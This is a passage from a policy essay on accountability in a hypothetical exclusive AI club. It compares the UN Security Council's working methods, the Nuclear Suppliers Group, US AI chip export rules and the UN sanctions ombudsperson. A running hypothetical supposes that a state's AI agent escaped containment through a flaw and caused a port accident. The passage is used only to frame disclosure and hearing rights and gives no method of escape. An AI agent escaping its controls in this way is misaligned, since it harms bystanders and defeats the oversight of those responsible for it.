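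Expiry dates would also restrain the secretariat, which may have its own motive for hiding a breach. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken international rules by revealing how common they are and making other states feel more threatened. If news came out that A had started a forbidden training run, B might start one too. That risk could justify keeping the breach secret for a few weeks while A shut the run down, but an excluded state should not have to rely on the secretariat to decide when the danger has passed.

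The treaty could make secrecy expire by default, after a different period for each class of information, and require A to convince the judge whenever it wanted longer. After the port accident, A could then keep the agent's code secret indefinitely and withhold details of the flaw that let it escape for up to 90 days, but it could not withhold the date its engineers first knew of the flaw.

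## Hearings and observer seats at the UN Security Council

After the port accident, the port's government may want not only a published date but also a chance to question state A in person, at the meeting where the club's members decide what to do. The UN Security Council has let outsiders into such meetings since 1946, on terms its members choose.

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, unless it is procedural. Every UN member must carry out the Council's binding decisions, such as sanctions, so at any time 178 governments have to obey a body in which they have no vote. An AI club that could cut off any country's supply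 of chips would put the countries outside it in much the same position.

Outsiders have few ways to hold the Council to account. Keohane points out that it faces no voters, that financial markets have little influence over it, and that the International Court of Justice does not review whether its acts are constitutional. Governments outside the Council therefore depend largely on what they can achieve by attending its meetings and speaking.

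### Watching, speaking, being consulted and voting

A government that is only present can watch, and one that is given a hearing can also speak, though often after the members have made up their minds. Consultation is worth more than a hearing because the drafters ask a government for its views while they can still change the text, but only a vote gives a government a share in the decision.

The UN Security Council describes most of its channels for outsiders in Note 507, a compendium of working methods that it first issued in 2006. The latest version is *Note by the President of the Security Council* (S/2024/507, 2024). It is guidance, in which members mostly "encourage" one another or "intend" to do things. Even the Council's formal rules of procedure have been provisional for eighty years.

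| Channel | What a non-member gets | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|
| Public meeting | A seat from which to watch | Open to every UN member |
| Rule 37 invitation | A chance to speak | The Council, case by case |
| Closed consultations | Perhaps a briefing afterwards | The Council's president |
| Arria-formula meeting | An informal exchange with members | Whichever member convenes it |
| Troop contributors' meeting | Consultation before the Council renews a peacekeeping mission | Open to the contributing states |
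| Annual report | A written account, which the Assembly debates | Council members approve the text |

A government uses rule 37 by asking the Council's president for permission to take part in a meeting. The president reads out the names at the start, and if no member objects, those governments may speak but not vote. The UN Charter requires the Council to invite the parties to any dispute under discussion. For other states, the Council judges whether the matter specially affects them.

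Whether a state outside the Council can speak depends as much on the meeting's format as on the rule. Any UN member can ask to speak in an "open debate", but a "debate" is for states with a direct concern or special interest. At a "briefing", the Council normally hears only its briefers and its own members. On 19 August 2026, the Council invited 49 non-members to an open debate on its working methods, according to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* (2026). The president asked each speaker to finish within five minutes.

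Members also meet in closed consultations, which other governments cannot attend. *Working Methods* (2025), from the independent organisation Security Council Report, lists 285 public meetings, 20 private meetings and 124 closed consultations for 2024. Members do much of their bargaining in the consultations and need not tell outsiders what anyone offered or refused, so the Council is less open than these figures suggest.

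Arria-formula meetings let outsiders address Security Council members even if a permanent member objects. They are named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador who in 1992 invited his colleagues to hear a priest from Bosnia over coffee. Any Council member can call a meeting and invite whomever it likes, so an outsider needs the support of only one of the fifteen members. But the meetings are informal, and the Council takes no decisions at them.

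States that send soldiers on peacekeeping missions get something closer to real consultation. Council members have agreed to consult them, preferably a week before considering whether to renew or change a mission's mandate, and to show them the Secretary-General's report beforehand. These states have leverage that most outsiders lack, because the mission needs their troops. But India complained in August 2026 that these states still had no part in the decisions.

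The Council can hear an organisation often without consulting it on decisions. The African Union's observer said in the same debate that the Council invites it to speak more often than any other regional organisation. Yet members rarely consult it while drafting the decisions they expect it to carry out. Britain, France and the United States have long done most of that drafting, and members call the state that leads it the "penholder". Note 507 encourages penholders to consult affected countries early, but they face no penalty if they don't.

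The Council's annual report is unlikely to criticise any member, because every state that served during the year must approve its introduction, including the permanent members whose conduct it describes. A member can still dissent publicly, as Sierra Leone did in 2025 when it dissociated itself from a section on Western Sahara that it considered inaccurate.

The Council has something like an observer seat in its closed consultations. Newly elected members may sit in for the three months before their terms begin and watch negotiations over draft texts, as long as they don't take part. The Council offers this only to states that are about to become members and therefore have a reason to keep its secrets.

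### The Small Five

At a UN summit in 2005, world leaders failed to agree on enlarging the Council but agreed that it should become more transparent and more accountable to other states. Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland, which became known as the Small Five, decided to press for new working methods. These did not require a Charter amendment, which any permanent member could have blocked. They also mattered more to small states than extra seats would have, since most small states rarely serve on the Council.

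The Small Five circulated proposals in November 2005 and put a draft resolution to the General Assembly in March 2006. Later that year the Council issued the first Note 507. Pressure from the Small Five may have helped, but Japan, then an elected member of the Council, led the work on the note.

In 2012 the Small Five tried again with 20 recommendations, none of which would have bound the Council. The group asked the permanent members not to use the veto to block action against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It also wanted more information for other states about planned peacekeeping missions, fairer procedures for people on sanctions lists and a larger role for the Assembly in choosing the Secretary-General.

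On 16 May the Swiss ambassador, Paul Seger, introduced the draft and withdrew it at the same meeting. He said the permanent members feared that the proposals could be divisive or "used against them", according to the United Nations' *Switzerland Withdraws Draft Resolution in General Assembly* (2012). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the permanent members also argued that a piecemeal text would disrupt the wider talks on reforming the Council.

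A procedural dispute made the draft harder to pass. Harrington (2016) recounts in *The Working Methods of the United Nations Security Council* that leaked legal advice concerned whether the draft needed a two-thirds majority, and that Seger called the legal arguments against his side "utterly wrong and biased". Seger also said that nearly every government liked the contents but that many were not ready to act. The permanent members thus stopped the draft, which contained only recommendations, without having to vote against it in public. Opponents of stronger reporting under the nuclear treaty also avoided having to reject a text in public in 2026, because the conference's president never put the final draft to a decision.

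### A larger coalition and its code of conduct

In 2013 a larger alliance, the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency group (ACT), took over the campaign. It has 27 small and medium-sized member states, including all of the Small Five except Singapore. Its size gave it more chances to work from inside the Council. Harrington counts six members that had served there or were serving by 2016.

ACT launched a code of conduct in 2015. Signatories promise to support timely action against genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and not to vote against a credible draft resolution for that purpose. A government that dislikes a draft can still vote against it on the grounds that it would not work and so is not credible. By August 2026, 130 states had signed, including 11 of the Council's 15 members. France and Mexico promote a separate pledge under which the permanent members would together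 suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity. It had 121 supporters.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because most signatories have no veto to give up. Britain joined the code in 2015 and France champions its own pledge, but both were promising to continue what they already did. Neither had used its veto since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution that condemned the US invasion of Panama. China, Russia and the United States, which cast every veto from 1990 to 2025, have not joined the code.

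### A debate after every veto

Liechtenstein, a former member of the Small Five, then led the most successful of these reforms. The General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 by consensus on 26 April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. The Assembly also invites the Council to send it a special report on the veto before the debate, and the state that cast the veto may speak first.

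A vetoing state cannot prevent the Assembly's debate, because it is held automatically. This partly meets a condition that Keohane quotes from the literature on accountability, that the "initiative must be held by the questioners". But the state can ignore the questions or repeat its Council speech, and the Assembly need not adopt any conclusion.

By November 2025 the permanent members had cast 23 vetoes under the new procedure, on 17 draft resolutions and three amendments (two members sometimes vetoed the same text). Security Council Report found that the Assembly had discussed every veto. Under the 2024 version of Note 507, the Council's annual report also lists the special reports on vetoes. On the constraint test, this is a clear and dependable change of procedure.

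### Whether any permanent member changed its vote

The voting record shows little sign of a deeper effect. Permanent members cast 13 vetoes, on eight drafts, in the three and a half years before the resolution, and 23 in the three and a half years after it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, so it doesn't prove the debates were useless.

Liechtenstein told the Council in August 2026 that vetoes had since become less frequent. That could mean the permanent members were showing restraint, or that other governments had given up. Portugal warned that the prospect of a veto can discourage negotiations before anyone has tabled a draft. Liechtenstein complained that during the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, Council members had gathered co-sponsors for drafts and then failed to put them to a vote. When a permanent member stops a draft before a vote, it casts no veto, so the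 Assembly holds no debate.

The closest thing to a changed vote came over Gaza. The United States vetoed drafts calling for a ceasefire in December 2023 and February 2024, but in March 2024 it abstained and let one pass. By then it had faced heavy criticism in the General Assembly and from American voters and close allies, and the new text differed from the earlier ones. The United States vetoed another ceasefire draft that November. The Assembly's debates may have added a little to the pressure, but American politics and the wording of the text are more likely explanations for the abstention.

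Permanent members have also ignored a binding rule in Article 27(3) of the Charter, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. In August 2026 Romania said that Council members had disregarded this rule many times, and Estonia wanted it added to Note 507. Repeating the rule in that weaker document is unlikely to help unless someone other than the voting state can decide who counts as a party.

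### Committees without chairs

The Council's November 2025 debate on working methods was meant to address the late appointment of committee chairs, uneven use of rule 37 and the choice of the next Secretary-General, among other guiding questions listed the day before in Security Council Report's *Working Methods Open Debate* (2025). Nine months later, governments were still complaining about all three, and the problem of late appointments had become worse.

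The committees oversee sanctions and other continuing work. By custom, members agree on all the chairs as a package, so one disputed post can hold up every appointment. Note 507 sets a target of 1 October for a provisional agreement. Members did not agree on the 2025 chairs until 29 May. They still had no agreement on the 2026 chairs on 19 August, the longest delay since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979.

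This time the dispute was over who should chair the committee on sanctions against Iran. Western members hold that those sanctions came back into force in 2025, while Russia and Iran say the resolution behind them has expired. Germany blamed unnamed permanent members for blocking an agreement. Russia blamed a group of states for tying the appointments to their own demands. France and Britain each said they had been flexible.

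The Council's president for the month handled urgent committee business, but other work stopped. Working groups were not functioning, and the one on children in armed conflict could not adopt conclusions on a backlog of country reports. Sanctions committees could not hear briefings from UN agencies. The African Union had a particular grievance because most of the Council's sanctions concern African states, and several of the committees overseeing them had also gone without chairs for months in 2025. Countries uninvolved in the dispute over Iran thus lost a channel for their own concerns.

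Governments suggested filling the undisputed posts at once, appointing chairs for two years, or letting a vice-chair step in. ACT proposed that outgoing chairs could stay on until the members agreed on successors, which would make blocking an appointment much less useful. This would not work for every committee, because a chair whose country leaves the Council may no longer have the staff or standing to do the job.

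### Who gets invited

Council members often argue at length over which outsiders should speak, according to Security Council Report. Complaints about invitations are partly about predictability. Lithuania asked for earlier notice of when governments could sign up to speak, and for prompt confirmation that they were on the list. Bulgaria wanted the Council to accept that a country close to a war is specially affected by it. It also proposed that when the Council invites one party to a situation, any other party should get the same invitation on request.

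Bulgaria's second proposal would be especially useful to the port's government. If A may explain the accident to the club, the port's government should not have to rely on A's friends for a chance to reply. The timing of the reply also matters. Kyrgyzstan argued that an affected country does more good by speaking before members form their positions than by joining after the main discussions.

### Choosing a Secretary-General

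The selection of the Secretary-General is a better example of outsiders opening up a closed process. The Council recommends a candidate and the Assembly appoints them, but for decades the Council chose whom to recommend almost entirely in private. In June 2015 ACT wrote to the Council asking for a more open process, and Harrington reports that the letter prompted the Council's first discussion of the coming selection. That December the presidents of the Council and the Assembly sent all states an unprecedented joint letter inviting nominations. Candidates then answered governments' questions in public.

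The hearings changed the procedure and may also have influenced the result. António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, made a strong impression at them and was chosen as Secretary-General in 2016, although many governments had expected an Eastern European. But he was also experienced and well connected, and the Council's ballots were secret, so it is impossible to tell whether the hearings persuaded any permanent member to support him.

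Parts of the new process proved easy to abandon. In 2016 every candidate appeared before the Assembly and met Council members before a straw poll, an informal ballot in which members show whom they would support. In the first straw poll of the next contest, on 30 July 2026, the Council included a candidate who had not gone through the same steps. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, had asked it not to consider such candidates. The United States replied that the agreed rules allowed it, and accused her of overreach for surveying the audience at a public event with the candidates. The American reading appears to be right, because the hearings were never formally required.

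Council members also failed to agree on publishing the results of the polls, which leaked anyway. Singapore's ambassador argued that these leaks damage the credibility of both the process and the Council (Gafoor, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor*). The leaks also leave outsiders with figures they cannot verify. A member that leaks can choose what to reveal, and the Council as a whole is not responsible for what gets out.

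### The case for private talks

The permanent members argue that diplomats bargain better in closed meetings. France said in the August 2026 debate that the Council has to take decisions and cannot become only a platform for advocacy, so it needs a place for candid talk. China called for more internal consultations. Russia accused some members of staging propaganda shows in open meetings while discussing subjects awkward for themselves in closed ones.

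Governments without a veto make much the same case, so it can't be dismissed as an excuse invented by powerful states. Austria and Japan both defended closed consultations, and ACT itself proposed informal lunches and retreats without prepared statements.

But closed meetings don't guarantee frank discussion. Slovenia, which had recently left the Council, said that consultations had become little more than a continuation of the public briefing. It recalled only a handful of genuine exchanges and said ambassadors were attending less often. Portugal likewise urged members to stop reading out prepared statements in consultations. If these accounts are right, outsiders often lose information without getting the better diplomacy that secrecy is supposed to produce.

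The Council can also meet in private and still report on its talks afterwards. Egypt accepted that members need closed meetings but wanted the Council to formally inform other governments of what members had discussed and decided. Gafoor proposed a "summary record of decision points", which would give the results without revealing who had said what. Note 507 already encourages the president to suggest points for the press after consultations, but members must agree on them by consensus, so any member can block one it finds embarrassing.

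### A hearing that state A cannot cancel

An AI treaty could give the port's government a right to speak that doesn't depend on A's goodwill. Any state that reported serious damage from a member's AI system would be entitled to attend the part of the meeting about the accident, speak before the members took positions, and reply to that member. The members could then discuss technical details without the reporting state present. To discourage frivolous claims, the secretariat could first check that the damage had occurred and that some evidence linked it to the system.

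The members could still deliberate in private, but the secretariat would publish their decisions within two days without asking for their approval. If A blocked a decision, all the treaty's parties would meet within ten working days, as the General Assembly does after a veto. Because drafts can be abandoned before a vote, the port's government should also be able to call such a meeting if the members had taken no decision within 60 days.

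Before that meeting, A should have to answer written questions, as it would about its annual report. The General Assembly cannot demand this of a state that casts a veto. The port's government could then ask who decided to wait until day 24. That government would still have no vote, and A could still refuse to pay for the damage.

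## Export-control groups and the states they exclude

Governments that export nuclear technology form a supplier group, an informal club of states that agree on common controls over sensitive goods and technology. They agree on these rules in private, and most of the countries that buy from them learn the result afterwards. The Security Council, by contrast, holds most of its formal meetings in public. An exclusive AI regime could easily start as a supplier group, because it would need no treaty, only an understanding among the few governments whose companies make advanced chips.

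### How a supplier group restricts a sale

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) first met in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian reactor that ran on American heavy water. The group has grown from seven governments to 48, including China, Brazil and South Africa. It has no treaty, secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna keeps its records.

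Reitmann explains in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the guidelines have two parts. Part 1 covers nuclear material and equipment made for nuclear use, such as reactor parts. A country that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state should receive these only if it accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. Part 2 covers dual-use goods, such as certain pumps, valves and lasers, which ordinary industries also need. For these goods, the supplier assesses the risk that the buyer will misuse them or pass them on.

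In 2025 the Nuclear Suppliers Group revised its control-list entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. It adjusted the temperatures at which it controls them and added helium to the entry, according to the group's slides (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Technical experts advise on such changes, a committee of diplomats and officials discusses them, and the annual plenary adopts them by consensus. The group then posts the new list on its website, and each government writes it into national law.

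A company that wants to export a turboexpander applies to its own government for a licence, and the group does not vote on the sale. But a government that refuses a licence tells the other members, and any member considering the same sale should consult it first. One refusal can therefore make several sellers hesitate.

This division of labour makes it hard to know whom to hold to account. The group can say it refuses nobody, while a government that refuses a licence can say it is following the group's guidelines. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann argue in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (2025) that much of the criticism aimed at the NSG should go to individual states. That is fair for licences, but less so for the conditions, which the members write together.

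Three other groups work in much the same way. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, the Australia Group covers goods useful for chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. The NSG has the most members of the four and is the only one that includes China. All four publish their control lists but keep their discussions confidential. The missile regime and Wassenaar have held collective briefings for outsiders, which the NSG has only recently revived.

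### The promise of peaceful technology

Excluded states object that suppliers alone decide what everyone else may buy. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties promise to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Many developing countries think the group's conditions break that promise, and some critics call it a cartel. Egypt, for example, rejects demands that buyers first sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than the NPT requires.

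Some members share the complaint. In his opening speech to the group's plenary in Cape Town, South Africa's foreign minister urged suppliers to resist unwarranted restrictions on developing countries (Lamola, 2025, *Minister Ronald Lamola*). He added that these countries were claiming an entitlement and not asking for a favour.

Suppliers read Article IV more narrowly. The United States holds that the right is conditional, and that a supplier may first judge whether a sale serves the treaty's non-proliferation aims. France has argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items, though it has also suggested reviewing the NSG's rules on those items in case they are too strict. Another article of the NPT forbids nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states without inspections.

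They also argue that controls make trade possible. A government is more willing to sell a reactor if it trusts the buyer's assurances, and common conditions discourage competitors from winning orders by requiring less of buyers. Most members import nuclear goods themselves and have to give the same assurances as everyone else. Any state outside the group may also adopt the guidelines.

It is hard to measure how much trade the controls prevent. The group says that members have refused few NPT parties, and that nearly all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes closed to inspectors. But it does not collect or publish figures on refusals, so outsiders cannot check this. The European Union reports that its members refused 813 dual-use exports in 2022, worth 0.04 per cent of the value of all EU exports to the rest of the world. That total includes non-nuclear goods, and it leaves out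 buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

Maletta and her colleagues cite several studies that mostly attribute the success or failure of civilian nuclear programmes to domestic politics and economics, so the claim that the NSG holds back development has weak support. The complaint that excluded states have no say in the conditions is stronger, because it applies even to a country that gets every licence it wants.

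### Outreach and adherence

The NSG explains itself to outsiders in a paper known by its IAEA number, INFCIRC/539. The latest version, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), acknowledges that other states resent requirements made without their participation. Its reply, which counts as an answer under the constraint test, is that members understand the concern and have always aimed to prevent proliferation while helping peaceful trade.

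The group's chair also visits governments and speaks at seminars. In 2025 the group met African states that were using the guidelines or considering them. Tropepi (2026) described this work to the NPT review conference in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* and invited delegates to a lunchtime event on 15 May. The slides for that event explained why export controls exist, how the lists change and what the group had decided about turboexpanders the year before. They included no proposed changes for the audience to comment on.

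Companies that export goods such as pumps can help shape export controls, while countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group that need to buy those goods mostly get help applying the controls. The group's *Outreach* page says that industry can provide valuable input while governments draft new regulations. Governments outside the group may describe their own export controls to it and ask for advice.

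A state can also write to the head of the IAEA to declare that it will follow the guidelines. By 2025 India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates had done so, and many other states had copied parts of the lists into their own laws. Copying the lists saves them work, because a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every country to control such exports. But adherence gives a state no rights in the group, although it counts as a factor if the state applies to join. An adhering state must keep up with changes that others have decided.

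Outsiders have influenced the NSG through NPT conferences, though rarely in the direction that importers want. In 1990 a conference committee recommended that suppliers sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities, and the NSG adopted this rule in 1992. The recommendation made trade harder and suited the United States, which had pressed for the change. After the 1995 conference called for more openness, the group made procedural changes, holding its first international seminar in 1997 and opening a website in 2002.

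Members have better ways to change a rule than excluded states do. In 2011 the group made an additional protocol a condition for buying equipment to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Brazil had refused to sign one, but the new guideline accepted a regional inspection system as an alternative, apparently the one Brazil shares with Argentina. Both countries were members, so either could have blocked the text.

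Critics have since turned to the UN General Assembly, where China has sponsored three resolutions against "undue" restrictions on peaceful technology. The votes in favour rose from 78 in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, while 53 states voted against each time. The demands weakened as support grew, from control groups open to participation by all states in the 2022 text to groups that are "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" in the 2024 text. Many governments think that China's main target is American controls on chips, which have continued. Members of the groups have defended them more fully in response to the resolutions, but importers have not gained a right to take part.

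### India's exemption and Pakistan's complaint

The 1992 rule barred India from most nuclear trade because it had stayed outside the NPT and kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors. The United States had helped create the rule, but by 2005 it wanted India as a partner to balance China, and the two governments agreed to resume civilian nuclear cooperation. *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024) recounts how American pressure led the group's other members to grant India an exemption in 2008.

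In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to inspectors, sign an additional protocol, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the NSG's guidelines. Suppliers could then sell to the inspected plants while India kept its weapons. The text reproduced in Nonproarchive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) commits members to keep consulting one another about how the arrangement is carried out. The group's chair also consults India and reports back, which gives India a regular channel that other states do not get simply by following the guidelines.

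At least ten of the suppliers later signed nuclear agreements with India, so their conduct did change. But India obtained this by bargaining with the strongest supplier, and no outsider had held the group to its own standards. India's commitments probably made the exemption easier to defend, though they do not explain why the group considered exempting India.

India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. Under guidance from 2001, members should consider whether an applicant can supply controlled goods, follows the group's guidelines, has legal export controls, complies with the NPT or an equivalent treaty, and supports wider non-proliferation efforts. These are factors "among others", so failing one does not automatically exclude a state. France took part in the group before it joined the NPT.

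World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reports that the NSG's June 2016 plenary in Seoul made no decision on India and agreed to continue discussing states outside the NPT. China would not admit India without criteria that also opened the way for Pakistan. By some accounts, China alone blocked India's admission. India joined the other three export-control groups by 2018, but ten years after applying to the NSG, it was still collecting statements of support. Slovakia offered a "constructive approach" in June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

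Such statements may be worth little. Hibbs reports that several important suppliers opposed admitting either India or Pakistan in 2024, although some of them had officially supported India in principle. Closed meetings let a government support an applicant in public and oppose it in private, so India cannot be sure which governments it still has to persuade.

American support was enough to win India an exemption from a published rule, but not to overcome China's objection to its membership. The vague criteria restrained neither the United States nor China. The consensus requirement now also protects India's exemption, because every member would have to agree to revoke it. Membership is therefore less urgent for India as a buyer, though it would give India a say over the rules.

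Pakistan, which also applied in 2016, complains that the group treats it unequally. It wants criteria that apply to every state outside the NPT, while India wants the group to judge its case separately. Whichever country joined first could veto the other. Members could ask it to promise not to, but that would weaken the consensus rule.

The group has a serious reason to treat Pakistan differently. In 2004 Pakistan confirmed that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its nuclear programme, had passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the group could still publish a standard stating what controls Pakistan must operate, and for how long, before suppliers would trust it. Without one, Pakistan cannot tell whether better conduct would be enough.

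Pakistan has obtained reactors despite the rule because China supplies them. China relies on an exception for contracts made before 1992, but other members objected that the document it cited was not a supply contract. Russia had earlier used the same exception for sales to India, over similar objections. The NSG does not verify whether members apply the guidelines correctly, and China kept selling. The case is relevant to the constraint test because China, a powerful supplier, ignored other members, who had far more standing in the group than any importer.

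### Consulting buyers before a list changes

Most reform proposals try to make the group easier to follow from outside. Reitmann (2023), in *Reforming the ‘London Club’*, suggests publishing plenary agendas, national statements and meeting dates, so that other states and experts can send their views in time. Members could do some of this without consensus; Brazil, for instance, could publish its own statement. Maletta and her colleagues propose regular transparency reports, more national data on licences, and opportunities for outsiders to question particular changes to the lists.

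The group already publishes a short explanation of each change after the plenary, and could publish a draft beforehand. For the turboexpander entry, it might have given importers 60 days to comment. A company that liquefies helium for hospital scanners could have explained which machines it needed, and the group could have replied in writing before deciding. Importers would have had no veto, but members would have known about the hospitals' needs when they decided.

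Advance notice could help a smuggler buy goods before a new control begins. That risk is small when the group relaxes a control or corrects a technical detail. The group could consult adhering governments in confidence about a newly dangerous item, though some members may not trust those governments. The group's confidentiality is already under strain. It has not agreed to share information on refused exports even with the IAEA, partly because some members worry about commercial secrets.

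Political resistance may be harder to overcome. Reitmann expected China and Russia to oppose greater openness inside the NSG, even as China called for transparency in its UN resolutions. The group has since carried out one of his proposals by listing on its website the states that have declared adherence. This helps the group promote its guidelines without reducing its members' control over them.

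### AI chip rules made by one state

The main controls on AI chips come from the United States alone. In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it already required a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent anywhere in the world. But such a company could still rent computing power from a data centre in a third country.

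A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1 per cent of the capacity of one building at OpenAI's site in Abilene.

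The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries for which chip exports already needed a licence. The stated reason is the risk that buyers there will divert chips. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor needs one.

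| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | US chip rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 48 governments, by consensus | One government |
| Promise of access | Article IV of the NPT | No equivalent treaty on chips |
| Published explanation | A short note on each list change | The full rule and its stated reasons |
| Formal chance to comment | None | 60 days, starting when the rule takes effect |
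| Speed of change | Slow, because any member can object | As fast as one government chooses |

Unlike the NSG, the American rule lets foreign governments submit comments. But the comment period closes on 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The comments also go to BIS, which did not devise the policy alone. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. By early December, the comments had not led to any changes.

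In most other respects, outsiders get less from the American rule than from the NSG. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have all chaired the NSG and can argue for importers inside it, but no foreign government has a vote on the American rule. Even friendly countries can suffer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the rule's categories of trusted designer, and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval under another. The rule also abolishes a scheme that let foreign data centres get approval in advance, though it formally ends an unenforced plan to require licences worldwide.

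A single government can loosen a rule as quickly as it tightens one. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing by default exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, and began to judge applications case by case. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the change applied only to exports from the United States that met conditions such as independent testing. It followed an announcement by President Trump five weeks earlier, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). China, the main target of the controls, gained easier access to one kind of chip in the same year that Brazil and Malaysia faced new barriers. Like India with its exemption, China was a large country that the United States wanted to deal with, and it got special terms.

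Smaller countries can try to meet Washington's concerns. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United States put Malaysia on the list anyway. If the United States published a test for leaving the list and set a deadline for its own reply, Malaysia could show that it had met the conditions and ask for reasons if the licence requirement remained.

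## Complaint and review procedures short of a court

Malaysia can write to Washington about the American chip rule, but no US official has to reconsider the country's listing or reply by a certain date. To be assured of a review, Malaysia would need a contestation right, which has five parts: standing to challenge a decision, access to the reasons for it, an independent reviewer, a time limit, and a rule stating what effect the reviewer's finding has.

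Suppose the port's government asks to buy 20,000 AI chips to run software that defends its harbours and hospitals, and the club refuses. Without standing, the government has to persuade a member to complain on its behalf. If the club gives no reasons, the government can't tell whether it objects to the buyer, the site or the intended use. If the officials who refused the sale also hear the complaint, they will be reluctant to admit a mistake. With no time limit, they can delay a decision until the chips are obsolete. And if the rules don't say what effect a finding has, the club can still refuse the sale after the government wins its complaint.

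American export law offers an incomplete version of such a procedure. The Commerce Department normally warns an exporter that it intends to refuse a licence, and the exporter has 20 days to respond. After a refusal, the exporter can appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau that made the decision, so the reviewer is not independent. Nobody can use this appeal against a regulation, so Malaysia could not use it to get off the list.

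### A list without a hearing

The clearest case of powerful states accepting a right to challenge their decisions concerns individuals. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 and later extended them to Al-Qaida and ISIL. A committee of all fifteen Council members keeps the list of sanctioned people and organisations, and every UN member must freeze their money and bar listed people from entry. In the early years the committee often added a name based on one government's claims, without giving the person a hearing. Only a government could ask the committee to remove a name, and any of the fifteen members could block the removal.

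A listed person's chances of removal therefore depended on who would speak for him. In November 2001 the committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin over their links to a money-transfer network. Sweden lobbied for them, and the committee removed two the following year, but the third stayed on the list until 2006. That December the Council set up a "focal point", an office that accepted requests from listed people and forwarded them to governments. Listed people could now apply themselves, but they still had no reviewer to hear their case, and any committee member could still block a removal.

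### Kadi's two victories

The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001 on suspicion of financing Al-Qaida, which he denied. The European Union carries out UN sanctions through its own regulations, so it froze his assets in Europe. He sued in the EU courts, and a lower court held in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council required.

On 3 September 2008 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, overturned that ruling. The judges reviewed only the EU's regulation and claimed no authority over the Security Council. They annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi because nobody had told him the evidence against him or let him answer it.

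His money stayed frozen anyway. The judges left the measure in force for up to three months so the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, read his reply and listed him again. He went back to court and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the ruling in July 2013. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has enough factual support, and found that the EU authorities had produced no evidence for theirs. By then the UN committee had removed him from its list, in October 2012, but the United States kept him on a separate national list until 2014.

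### How the ombudsperson works

The committee removed Kadi from its list after a review by the UN Ombudsperson. The Council created that office through resolution 1904 in December 2009, fifteen months after Kadi's first court victory. At first the ombudsperson could only investigate and report, and a single committee member could still keep a name on the list. The lower EU court pointed to this weakness when it ruled for Kadi in 2010.

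In June 2011 the Council reversed the default, so that a name the ombudsperson recommends removing now comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The permanent members have vetoes there, so they kept some control. But in the office's first decade, no member referred a case and the committee never overruled a recommendation.

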